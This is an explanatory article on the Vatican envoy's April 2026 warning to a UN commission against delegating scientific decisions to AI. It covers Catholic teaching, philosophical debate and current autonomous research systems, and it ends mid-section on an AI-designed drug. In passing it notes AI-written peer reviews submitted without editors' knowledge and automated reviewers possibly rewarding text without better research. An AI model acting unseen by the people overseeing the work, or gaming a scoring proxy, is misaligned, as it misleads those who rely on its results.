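# The Vatican's April 2026 warning to the UN against delegating scientific decisions to AI

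## What did the Vatican's representative tell the UN, and in what setting?

In April 2026 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told a UN commission that delegating critical scientific decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) is a cause for deep concern. Balestrero represents the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church under the pope, at the United Nations in Geneva. He singled out medicine, health and bioethics. Bioethics is the study of moral questions that medicine and biology raise, such as when doctors may stop a treatment. AI here means computer systems that do work that used to need a trained person's judgement, such as reading an X-ray or choosing which experiment to run next.

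These words paraphrase Balestrero, and it would be unwise to credit him with more than they contain. They identify a practice and the three fields in which it troubled him most. They include no example of a decision handed to a machine, no benefit of AI that he acknowledged and no request to governments. The speech may have included all of these, but his remarks on other occasions are poor evidence of what he said on this one.

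### Which commission, and on which day

Balestrero was very probably addressing the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD). According to its *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), the commission met at the UN Office at Geneva from 20 to 24 April, with the priority theme "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence". The month and city are weak evidence on their own, because Balestrero speaks to many bodies in Geneva. The theme is better evidence, because a remark about AI and scientific decisions would have been directly on topic. He had also made statements to the panel that the commission convenes between sessions (Balestrero, 2024) and to its full session the following April (Balestrero, 2025).

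The identification of the session is still an inference. The commission's report lists the speakers in each debate, and the Holy See appears in none of the lists. The speakers in the AI debate on 20 April were ministerial-level representatives of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cuba and South Africa, delegates from seven other countries, including China and the United Kingdom, and observers for Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The lists for the ministerial round table and the next day's debate on the information society are longer. Balestrero may have submitted a written statement, which would not appear in a list of speakers. Delegations can do this, and the cover of his October 2024 text has the words "submitted by", but it is only a guess that he did so here. If he did address this session, he most likely spoke on 20 April, when delegates discussed AI and science.

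The CSTD is a subsidiary body of the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ that coordinates economic and social work. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) has hosted the commission's secretariat since 1993. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session* describes a forum in which governments plan, compare experience, anticipate trends and draw attention to disruptive technologies. International organisations, civil society and companies also take part. The commission cannot bind any government. It drafts resolutions and recommends them to the Council, and in April 2026 it recommended two.

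The commission focuses on development, which shapes its approach to AI. UNCTAD opened the session by framing the commission's purpose as a question: "who benefits when technology leaps forward – and who gets left behind?" Much of what the delegates drafted that week is about unequal access to broadband, training, data and computing power. If this was Balestrero's audience, his concern that people hand too much to AI differed from most of the agenda, which was about poor countries having too little of it.

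### The speaker and his vote

Balestrero is an apostolic nuncio, or papal ambassador, and has held the Geneva post since 2023, according to Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024). Vatican City State's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and the Human Person* (2026) lists his titles as permanent observer to the UN office and specialised institutions in Geneva, permanent observer to the World Trade Organization and representative to the International Organization for Migration. He discussed outer space, world peace and the ethics of AI in an interview with EWTN News, which appeared in the National Catholic Register's *From AI to Outer Space*.

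He speaks for the Holy See, which is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory in Rome where the pope lives. The Holy See is itself a subject of international law, and it signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors. It is not a member of the UN. Since 1964 it has been a permanent observer, so its representative may speak at UN meetings but not vote. In 2004, General Assembly resolution 58/314 set out what the Holy See may do in the Assembly's work. It may join the general debate, reply to other speakers, have its communications circulated as official documents and co-sponsor draft resolutions that refer to it, but it may not put forward candidates.

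Observers at the CSTD also include UN member states that do not currently sit on the commission. Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the Russian Federation all spoke as observers at the 2026 session, so the Holy See's position there is less unusual than it sounds. Unlike these member states, however, the Holy See cannot vote when a resolution on AI reaches the General Assembly.

An observer's influence therefore depends on persuading others, and a speech is a modest way to do that. Balestrero's 2025 statement to the commission is about 350 words long, which takes some three minutes to read aloud. UNCTAD published it with a disclaimer that the views are the contributor's and not necessarily the UN's. The Vatican "warned the UN" only in the sense that its envoy warned a meeting of delegates.

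### What he had told the commission a year earlier

Balestrero's 2025 statement shows how much of the 2026 warning was new to this audience. He gave it on 9 April 2025, under an agenda item on progress since the World Summit on the Information Society, a pair of UN meetings in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 about spreading access to information technology.

Balestrero began with that access, telling the delegates that many developing countries lacked the infrastructure, money and expertise to use new technologies. He said progress towards affordable connections for everyone had been poor, above all in the least developed countries. He described broadband as a means to an end, because people without it lose out on schooling, jobs and social services.

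He then granted that technologies, including AI, offer new solutions to a wide range of challenges, but he called it a misconception that technology can solve every problem. He used a phrase from Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, the "technocratic paradigm", for an outlook that disregards human dignity, fraternity and social justice for the sake of efficiency. He listed several specific risks: education turned into a commodity, harm to workers, human relations moving onto screens, deepfakes and misinformation, and violations of privacy.

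He called it an ethical concern that a few companies hold most of the power over mainstream AI applications, citing the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. He also said that AI urgently needed governing, and welcomed the work then under way to set up a scientific panel on AI at the UN as a first step in the right direction. He asked for regulation under which "all legal entities remain accountable" for their use of AI and its consequences, with safeguards for transparency and privacy.

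The 2025 speech does not mention medicine, health, bioethics or machines making scientific decisions. This is surely due in part to its agenda item, which concerned the information society, but the two speeches also raise different problems. In 2025 he asked for accountability, which settles who must answer for a decision after it has gone wrong. The 2026 warning is about who makes the decision in the first place. A liability rule would not by itself address that, because a hospital could accept full legal liability for its software and still let the software decide everything.

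### Three degrees of handing over a decision

People hand decisions to machines to different extents, so a warning against "delegating" them could apply to some arrangements but not others.

A woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that doctors use to look for cancer. The clinic must then decide whether she can wait until her next routine screening or should come back for more tests. An AI system can help by scoring how suspicious the image looks. The clinic sets a cut-off, and the system treats any scan that scores above it as suspicious. Whether the woman is called back then depends on how the clinic uses that result.

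Under the first arrangement, the AI advises and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, decides. The radiologist looks at the scan, the AI's score and perhaps a mark on the area that raised it. The radiologist is free to ignore the score. This is what doctors and regulators usually mean by decision support.

In the next arrangement, the AI decides and a person can veto. The system sorts each scan into "normal" or "recall" and prepares the letter to the patient. The radiologist can open any case and overrule the result until a deadline, such as the end of the day. Otherwise, the letter goes out.

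Finally, the AI can decide alone. It reads the scan, the clinic's computer sends the letter, and no doctor sees the image.

The quickest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens when the radiologist does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the radiologist does | If the radiologist does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advises, person decides | Looks at every scan and decides | The patient gets no result |
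| AI decides, person can veto | May open a scan and overrule the AI | The AI's result stands |
| AI decides alone | Has no part in the reading | The AI's result stands |

The last two rows have the same outcome, so a veto is only as effective as the time and attention behind it. Suppose a radiologist has one hour to review 300 scans and can veto the AI system's reading of any of them. That leaves twelve seconds for each scan. A doctor officially oversees every reading, but most of the letters go out on the AI system's reading alone, and a visitor to the clinic would struggle to distinguish this from having no doctor at all.

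Clinics can also mix the arrangements. A clinic might let the system clear the least suspicious scans by itself and send the rest to a doctor with the score attached. It might use the score to set the order in which doctors read scans, so that a woman whose scan ranks low waits longer. Her doctor still makes the diagnosis, but the score determines how long she waits, and nobody reviews that. It makes more sense to ask how far someone has delegated a particular decision than whether a hospital "uses AI".

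### What the warning covers

On any ordinary reading, Balestrero's warning applies to the AI-alone arrangement, because a clinic that lets software send out cancer results with no doctor involved has delegated the decision.

Taking advice is not delegation, at least in principle. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion has not delegated the decision, and neither has one who consults a score on a screen. One could object that a doctor who always follows the score has in effect given up the decision. That is a fair point about how people behave, and evidence on doctors' behaviour could settle it, but it would stretch the word "delegating" to cover a tool that leaves the choice with the doctor.

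Readers will disagree about whether the warning covers the veto arrangement. People normally delegate decisions while keeping some power to overrule them. A minister who delegates planning decisions to an official can usually call one back, and we still say that the minister delegated them. If a veto only limits delegation in this way, the warning would cover a good deal of software that its makers describe as having a "human in the loop". Those who would exclude the arrangement can argue that nobody has handed over control if a person keeps the final word. The sentence being interpreted is also a paraphrase, so the ordinary usage of a word is only a limited guide to its meaning.

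"Critical" is harder to define. It could mean that the stakes are high, or that much else depends on the decision. Most women who attend mammogram screening do not have cancer, so most readings change nothing, and a clinic might call them routine. But for a woman who has a tumour, the reading may be the most important decision anyone makes about her that year, and no one knows in advance who has one. "Critical" could describe the whole class of decisions, which would include every scan, or only individual cases, which someone would first have to identify. In the mixed arrangement above, the AI system identifies them.

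The word "scientific" is even more ambiguous. In the narrow sense, a scientific decision is one made in research, such as which hypothesis to test, which molecule to make, or whether the data support the conclusion. Reading a patient's scan applies science without adding to it. But Balestrero singled out medicine and health, where most decisions apply science in this way, so the narrow sense seems too narrow. Bioethics requires an even broader sense, since whether to stop a dying patient's treatment depends on medical facts but can't be settled by experiment. Delegates at a commission on science policy might equally have taken the phrase to mean a government's choice of which research to fund. His use of "especially" also implies that the concern extends beyond the three fields, though not how far.

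In the paraphrase of his April 2026 remarks, Balestrero expressed deep concern about delegating scientific decisions to AI but did not ask governments to forbid it. He has asked for prohibitions on other occasions. At a Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons in August 2024, Catholic News World reported, he called for a legally binding instrument and, until governments agreed on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using such weapons. In July 2026, he insisted that responsibility for the use of AI must remain with human decision-makers, according to Abouna, a Catholic news site based in Jordan, but that later statement does not establish what he asked for in April.

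A ban on machines deciding alone would in any case have been awkward to propose to a commission on development. Comparing an AI system with a radiologist assumes that a radiologist is available, but in a district that has an X-ray machine and nobody trained to read the images, the alternative to an unsupervised AI reading may be no reading at all. Someone who shares Balestrero's concern can answer that the district should train radiologists or send the images to doctors elsewhere. Both options require money, and they may take longer than a woman with a tumour can wait.

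## Why does the Catholic Church hold that some decisions must stay with people?

The Church holds that some decisions require moral judgement, which machines lack. The paraphrase of Balestrero's April 2026 warning includes no reasons, but the Vatican had already published many. *Antiqua et Nova*, the doctrinal note he cited to the same commission in 2025, explains them most fully. He presumably had this teaching in mind, though he may have argued differently.

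The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote the note, and Pope Francis approved it in January 2025. They wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped others would read it too.

### The argument, step by step

The Vatican does not set out its reasoning as premises and a conclusion. Put in that form, it looks like this:

| Step | Claim | Paragraphs |
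| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Human intelligence is more than step-by-step reasoning. It includes grasping some truths directly, and it develops through having a body and living among other people. | 14, 16–20 |
| 2 | An AI system performs tasks by calculating from data. It imitates some products of human thought without the understanding behind them. | 12, 30–33 |
| 3 | A moral agent acts freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences. Between a person and a machine, only the person is one. | 39 |
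| 4 | Deciding on a patient's treatment takes ethical judgement, and someone must carry the responsibility. | 74 |
| 5 | Only a moral agent should make a decision of that kind. | Unstated |
| 6 | Therefore people must make treatment decisions and never delegate them to AI. | 74 |

The document does not defend the claim that only a moral agent should make such decisions. Paragraph 74 moves from doctors' responsibility to the ban on delegation with the words "As a result", which seems to assume that nobody can delegate a decision and still be responsible for it. Most of the serious objections target that inference.

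### What the machine is supposed to lack

Computer scientists have often defined intelligence by results. In the Turing test, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican rejects this approach in paragraphs 10 to 12 because it measures only how well a system performs intellectual tasks, not how the system arrives at its answers.

The Vatican prefers a distinction from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas between two ways a single mind works. *Ratio*, or reason, is working something out. *Intellectus*, or intellect, is seeing that something is true, and all reasoning depends on it because an argument has to start somewhere. A doctor who infers from blood tests that a patient's kidneys are failing is using *ratio*. She ordered the tests because she sees, without having to infer it, that the patient's suffering matters. An AI system can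 make the inference about the kidneys, perhaps better than she can. But according to paragraph 31, it stays inside a logical and mathematical framework, and in the Vatican's view nothing in that framework corresponds to seeing that suffering matters.

The Church holds that human knowledge involves the body, because it regards body and soul as one nature. In paragraph 17 the Vatican adds that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. On this view, people learn from sensation and emotion, and from one another. Paragraph 33 gives the examples of an illness, an embrace of reconciliation and a sunset.

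This is more convincing as a description of people than as a limit on machines. Engineers can give an AI system a robot body, and developers already train AI systems on a vast record of what people have written about being ill. The Vatican replies in paragraph 31 that training on recorded experience is different from having experience. That is true, but a doctor who has never had a stroke can treat stroke patients well, so we still need to know how much the difference matters to a particular decision.

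The Vatican also wavers on how permanent the limit is. In paragraph 32 it says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". This is a claim about present technology, and an engineer could in principle refute it by building something better. In a footnote to paragraph 10, the Vatican makes the much stronger claim that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would still be "functional", meaning that it would do what a mind does without being one. No performance could refute that claim, because it doesn't count performance as evidence of a mind.

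One reason not to define intelligence by results is that the definition could affect how people judge human worth. If intelligence is the ability to perform tasks, and people measure human worth by intelligence, then an unconscious patient is worth less than a healthy one. The Vatican raises this danger in paragraph 34 of its note and answers that a person's dignity does not depend on skills or achievements. Someone could share this worry without accepting the rest of the note.

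### From responsibility to "never"

The general rule in *Antiqua et Nova* is more permissive than its rule for medicine. In paragraph 46, the Vatican holds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for "the power they have delegated". Delegation comes with conditions: the algorithms should be trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and users should not become too dependent on them. On social and economic decisions, paragraph 94 repeats Francis's advice to be "cautious" about delegating judgements to algorithms.

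On treatment decisions, the Vatican goes beyond caution and says in paragraph 74 that they "should never be delegated to AI". The surrounding paragraphs suggest why. They describe health workers as guardians and servants of human life, and recall that the Hippocratic Oath gave their profession an ethical side. The Vatican welcomes AI that helps with diagnosis, offers new treatments or reaches isolated patients. But it warns that leaving the sick to deal with a machine instead of a person would deepen the loneliness that often comes with illness. It also rejects using AI to choose who gets treatment mainly on grounds of cost or efficiency.

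The complaints about loneliness and responsibility would rule out different things. If a hospital let software pick every drug and had a kind, unhurried nurse explain each choice, it would meet much of the complaint about loneliness but none of the one about responsibility. A doctor who made every decision but never met a patient would meet only the complaint about responsibility.

The prohibition is also narrower than Balestrero's warning because it concerns treatment. Reading a mammogram is diagnosis, which the Vatican mentions among the tasks that AI may assist. But paragraph 74 also refers more loosely to decisions that "touch upon" patients' lives, and calling a woman back for more tests surely does that. A chemist who lets software choose which molecule to make next is not treating anybody. So *Antiqua et Nova* provides a clear basis for the medical part of Balestrero's concern, while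 his concern about "critical scientific decision-making" in general would have to rest on the broader and less strict rule about delegated power.

### Choosing and deciding

Pope Francis drew the distinction between choosing and deciding that underlies much of this position on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, held that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Francis said that a decision requires practical evaluation, and he connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. America (2024), a Catholic magazine, reported that he read out only part of his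 text for lack of time, so the leaders may not have heard this passage. The Vatican's bulletin for that day contains the full address.

The Vatican's *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* also makes this contrast in Italian, using the verbs *scegliere* for choosing and *decidere* for deciding.

Suppose an 84-year-old man has a tumour that surgeons could remove. Software compares the options and makes a choice, in Francis's sense, by selecting the operation because patients like him live longer on average if they have it. Somebody still has to ask whether this man most wants a longer life, given that he may spend several months of it recovering in hospital. A programmer could add a questionnaire about his wishes and let the software weigh the answers, but somebody would have to decide how much each answer counts, and the man may change his mind when the surgeon explains what recovery involves.

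Francis gave the example of judges who, when considering home confinement, use programs that predict whether a prisoner will offend again. These programs use categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, and may also use ethnic origin, education or credit rating. Francis objected that the categories may carry prejudice, a fault that better data might reduce. He also objected that human beings develop and can surprise us, "something that a machine cannot take into account". A statistician would answer that a forecast of a 30 per cent risk already allows for surprises, since it implies that most such prisoners will not reoffend. Francis's point is stronger as an argument about fairness, because a forecast can't settle whether it is fair to keep this prisoner locked up on the basis of what others like him did.

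He concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". But he also asked for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", so he evidently expected the programs to keep making choices. He made no such allowance for weapons, saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

Francis told the G7 that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds. Newer systems have made that description outdated. The distinction between choosing and deciding still holds, because a machine could produce original ideas without having any view about what a patient's remaining years are for.

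### A computer scientist's version

Nearly half a century earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), had reached a similar conclusion without the theology. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, explains that he saw deciding as computation, which a programmer could eventually automate, and choosing as the product of judgement, which only people could do. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* gives the same account. Francis used the two words the other way round, writing that machines choose and people decide.

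Weizenbaum's worry came from his own work on ELIZA, a program he created in 1966 that held a conversation in English. One version, DOCTOR, replied to a user's remarks with follow-up questions, as a psychiatrist might. Weizenbaum was appalled that colleagues who knew how it worked asked for privacy while they confided in it, according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), and that psychiatrists proposed using such programs with real patients.

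Weizenbaum thought it appropriate for an automatic pilot to keep an aeroplane on a set course, but not for a program to interview psychiatric patients and write up their profiles, even if it worked. He believed that people know some things only because they have human bodies, and others only because other human beings have treated them as human. Some of that knowledge, he thought, is lost when it is put into symbols. His points are similar to the Vatican's about embodiment and relation to others, but he made them without referring to a soul.

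Weizenbaum also stated the moral claim more bluntly than the Vatican does. He granted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" judicial or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The philosopher James Moor (1979) quoted this passage in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* in order to attack it, complaining that "bases" was unclear. It could mean the machine's inner workings or the reasons given for its decisions, and Moor saw no proof that either must always be unacceptable.

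Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A doctor from another culture may know more about a patient's disease than anyone in the village, and a computer may be very good at decisions about infections even though it never catches one. This is right about infections, where a decision can be judged by whether the patient recovers, but less obviously right about psychiatry, where being understood by someone may be part of the treatment.

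### What Leo XIV added

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, addressed AI in medicine five months before Balestrero's speech. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for medical ethics, held a congress on the subject in Rome from 10 to 12 November 2025. In his message to the participants, *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2025) said that technology had brought significant benefits to medicine. But he insisted that medical professionalism can never be reduced to solving a problem, because it also requires the ability to communicate and be close to others. He said that technical devices must not detract from the relationship between patients and their carers, and that AI must improve both that relationship and the care itself. He added that the people responsible for AI in medicine also have a duty to guard human life. He also warned about the economic interests at stake and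 asked for cooperation across borders.

In this message, Leo quoted paragraph 71 of *Antiqua et Nova*, on the vocation of health workers, but did not repeat the ban in paragraph 74. The omission is not very significant, since a short greeting to a congress need not restate every rule. Still, the message is better evidence for the Church's concern about relationships than for its view of who may decide.

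Leo XIV discussed responsibility much more fully in his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter of high authority. The Vatican released it on 25 May 2026, about a month after Balestrero's speech, so it cannot have been a published source for his warning, but it shows how the Church's thinking developed. In paragraph 99, Leo wrote that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not bear responsibility for consequences. In paragraph 102, he wrote that people may end up delegating decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputation entirely to automated systems.

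In paragraph 105, Leo asked for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it for a particular decision. *Antiqua et Nova* had already asked for accountability at each stage, in paragraph 44. Leo's most practical addition was to define accountability as being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and, where necessary, challenge it and remedy the harm. He acknowledged in paragraph 98 that this is difficult, observing that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them and that even the developers have a limited understanding of how the systems work.

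In paragraph 198, Leo XIV then criticised talk of "artificial moral agents", arguing that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concluded that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Leo was writing about weapons and war, so it would be rash to turn the phrase into a medical rule, although taken by itself it would cover a good deal of medicine, including amputation and switching off a ventilator. The phrase does suggest a test that paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et Nova* lacks, which is whether anyone can undo the decision, as doctors can with many treatment decisions.

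In the same paragraph, Leo supported building values and sound judgement into AI systems as far as possible. He can therefore accept that some systems behave better than others, but he claims that good behaviour doesn't make a system answerable.

### Does the argument need God?

Parts of the Church's argument depend on religious belief. The Vatican bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, and in paragraph 17 it attributes free will and the intellect's highest powers to the soul. A delegate in Geneva who holds none of these beliefs has no reason to accept the Vatican's account of intelligence as it stands.

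The claim about moral agency holds up well without belief in God. An atheist can agree that a moral agent must understand what it is doing, be free to do otherwise and accept the consequences, and that hospital software meets none of these conditions. Weizenbaum shows that the points about the body and human company can also be made on secular grounds. The conclusion about treatment follows from the moral-agency claim and the unstated premise that only moral agents should make such decisions, neither of which mentions God.

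Theology gives the Church a reason to treat the limit as permanent. Someone who judges only by the evidence can hold that today's systems have no conscience but must be ready to look again at next year's. Someone who thinks that conscience belongs to a being with a soul can say "never" with more confidence. Weizenbaum also said "never", because he thought a machine could never have a human life, but he then had to show that only a human life gives the knowledge a decision needs. Moor's reply about infections challenges that claim. Whether the limit is permanent hardly matters for a warning about what hospitals were doing in 2026, but it would matter a great deal for a rule that governments meant to keep for fifty years.

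### Thermostats, lotteries and agents without minds

The fact that AI is not a moral agent does not by itself show that it should decide nothing. People already leave some decisions to things that are not moral agents, and hardly anyone objects. A thermostat switches on the heating automatically, a coin toss settles which football team kicks off, and some schools fill their last places by lottery.

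A defender of the Church can reply that these cases are harmless because people did the judging first. The school holds its lottery after concluding that the remaining children have equal claims, so the draw doesn't decide a moral question. The householder chose the temperature. Treatment is different, on this view, because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. A patient may fear the operation more than the disease, or want above all to be at her daughter's wedding in June.

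This is a good reply, but it protects only decisions in which something remains to be weighed. An insulin pump can adjust its own dose while the patient sleeps. If its software counts as AI, a strict reading of paragraph 74 forbids this, since the dose is treatment, and the patient would have to be woken to approve each adjustment. A more sensible view is that the doctor and patient chose a safe range of blood sugar and the pump keeps to it. But anyone who takes this view accepts that people can settle a matter beforehand and leave the rest to a machine, so the remaining disagreement is over how much they can settle beforehand.

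Moor would have added that the lottery is a poor comparison for AI. He distinguished two senses of making a decision. The narrow sense is just arriving at one, as when someone picks a card, while the broad sense includes investigating and evaluating the options. A coin toss is a decision only in the narrow sense. Moor's example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each possible position with a formula. By playing many games, some against itself, it learned which features of a position deserved more weight, and it eventually beat a champion. Moor called this a paradigm of decision-making. He did not think consciousness was necessary, because people make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

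Francis would presumably say that Samuel's program was choosing, not deciding, so part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Moor insisted on the word "decision" because "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control." He feared that a weaker word would lead people to underestimate how much control they were giving away. Francis shared that fear, but he wanted to use the weaker word for what machines do.

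Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that something can be a moral agent without a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, acts with some independence, adapts, and can do good or harm. On their account, a program can be the source of a harm, and people can correct or remove it for that reason without blaming it, whether or not they find a person at fault. This view is attractive in practice when hundreds of people have worked on a system and none did anything plainly wrong.

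The best reply is that Floridi and Sanders describe something real but use "moral agent" differently from the Vatican. For the Vatican, a moral agent acts freely and accepts the consequences, which Floridi and Sanders do not require of a program. Their account also does not imply that a program should be in charge. A family that wants to know why a hospital stopped treating their father needs a person who can give reasons and, if the reasons were bad, apologise. Leo XIV is writing about weapons when he insists in paragraph 200 that blame must not disappear into "the machine", but the point applies equally here. Whether anyone can fairly carry that blame is a separate problem.

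### If the machine does better

Some of the Church's objections are that biased data produce unjust decisions, that errors multiply across a health system, and that users grow too dependent on AI. These objections could be tested, and a good enough system would resolve them. But the Vatican's "never" does not depend on results, since paragraph 74 makes no exception for software that outperforms doctors. Francis gave the principle behind it at the G7, when he said that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes.

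Moor is the clearest opponent of the stronger claim. He rejected three possible rules, under which computers should never make decisions that people want to make, that people make better, or that people cannot override. If a computer's diagnoses and treatment suggestions saved many lives, he argued, there would be a powerful moral case for letting it decide, however much people enjoyed deciding. A less competent machine might still be preferable where the work is dangerous or very boring. And if computers drove cars more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever a person took back control, it could be right to remove the override, since a human veto would then make delegation less safe.

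Moor wanted proof of competence, and he thought the kind of proof should depend on the decision. In his view, a winning record is enough where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but people have to examine the reasons where standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays. His medical example was MYCIN, a 1970s program with more than 200 rules for choosing drugs against bacterial infections. It could explain its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Moor noted that the experts disagreed about some of the right answers.

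In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London made a related argument about modern systems, which are much harder to understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has a long history of treatments that were based on plausible theories but harmed patients. London concluded that careful proof of accuracy matters more than an explanation. This is an argument against the Vatican's demand, in paragraph 46, for transparent algorithms. It is a weaker argument against the rule that people must make some decisions, because a doctor can take accurate advice that she can't explain and still make the decision herself.

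The best reply to London is that software is always accurate at a particular task. It may predict survival very well, but someone must still judge whether survival is the right aim for the 84-year-old with the tumour. The patient needs to know which outcome the software was designed to predict, but he doesn't need to know how it makes the prediction, just as he doesn't need to know the chemistry of aspirin.

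Moor would not have disagreed. His one absolute limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, made a very similar point in May 2026, on the day of the encyclical's release. Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026) reports that he called AI a precious aid that "cannot decide on its own what is right". Moor was a philosopher who judged machines by their results, and Pegoraro believes in the soul, but they agree that people should set the aims. They disagree about the thousands of decisions that follow once people have agreed on an aim.

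Take a hypothetical emergency, with invented figures, in which survival is plainly the aim. Doctors deciding alone save 900 of every 1,000 patients, and software deciding alone saves 920. Doctors who can overrule the software save 910, because they are wrong more often than right when they do. Anyone who objected to the software only because of its results should now let it decide. To hold to paragraph 74, however, a person must either accept ten more deaths per 1,000 patients or argue that doctors still make the decision if they adopt a standing policy of following the software and answer for that policy. Paragraph 46, on responsibility for delegated power, gives that argument some support, but paragraph 74 gives it very little.

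Doctors already accept, in the case of consent, that who decides can matter more than the result. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. But consent protects the patient's say, while paragraph 74 reserves the decision for human beings whatever the patient prefers. A patient who had seen the figures might ask for the software to decide, and the doctor would have to refuse.

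## Which scientific decisions does AI already make?

By late 2026, AI systems make many decisions alone in the parts of research done on computers. They pick an idea, write code to test it, run the test and keep or discard the result. People still decide which compounds a laboratory makes, which patients take a drug, which papers a journal publishes and who gets a grant. The table uses the same three arrangements as the mammogram example.

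| Step | What AI does | Usual arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a problem | Picks the question in a few experimental systems, but mostly works within a goal that people set | Person decides |
| Forming a hypothesis | Ranks drug targets and proposes explanations | AI advises, person decides |
| Designing and running experiments | Writes and runs code, and designs molecules for chemists to make | AI decides alone on a computer, but only advises in a laboratory |
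| Judging results | Scores its own work during a run | AI decides alone during the run, and people judge anything that affects patients |
| Reviewing papers | Writes some reviews, sometimes without the editor's knowledge | Person decides, at least officially |
| Awarding grants | Helps applicants to write proposals | Person decides |

### Systems that run a whole study

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with university researchers. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the system proposes an idea in machine learning, searches the literature, plans and runs experiments, analyses the results, writes a paper and reviews it. People supply the computing power and either a topic or a template of working code.

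Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop, a small meeting attached to a larger conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. That paper reported a negative result about a training method meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand to do with any paper that got through. Human reviewers checked the work, but workshops have a lower bar than main conferences, and three submissions are too few to estimate a success rate.

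The other evidence on this system is mixed. An independent evaluation cited in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found that its literature reviews were weak and its experiments often failed. The developers found that its papers improve with newer models and more computing power, but they measured this with their own automated reviewer. Some of the improvement could come from one model producing text that another model scores highly, even if the research is no better.

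*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares several newer systems by what people supplied and who checked the work. One system spent six days on computational physics, searching the literature, running calculations and drafting a manuscript. People gave it a field, a curated body of knowledge and points where its work had to pass review, and the checks tested whether its numbers were consistent. ScientistTwo took problems from published machine-learning papers, along with their data and measures of success. It also simulated the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies. AI reviewers judged its papers, and people scored some of them.

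Biomedical systems leave more decisions to people. Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, start from a goal that scientists set and return a ranked list of hypotheses, which human collaborators then test in a laboratory. Robin, for example, proposed that an existing glaucoma drug, ripasudil, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The collaborators' tests on cells supported the idea, but nobody yet knows whether the drug helps patients.

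Developers have evidently delegated the most decisions to AI where a computer can score the result. The same survey describes a system for writing scientific software that found improvements wherever "an executable metric existed", meaning a score that a program can calculate without human input. Such scores are common in machine learning but scarce in biomedicine.

In most of these systems, people also chose the question, or at least the field. Some researchers have begun to delegate that choice too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* examined complete, unfiltered runs in which AI agents formed their own questions. The stakes are low so far, because the choice affects only the run itself and a bad question just wastes some computing time. They would be much higher if a health ministry used a list of questions chosen by AI to decide which cancer research to fund for the next five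 years.

### One drug, from target to patient

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose both the protein that its drug rentosertib acts on and the molecule itself. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two drugs that US regulators approved for it in 2014 can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

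*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company did it. Its scientists used a program called PandaOmics, which combined several methods of ranking genes. They gave it data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of publications, grant applications and trial records. They told it to consider only kinases and receptor kinases, which are proteins that switch other proteins on and off, and to favour those that were new as targets for the disease and that a small molecule could reach. TNIK, a kinase nobody had studied as a target for this disease, ranked first.

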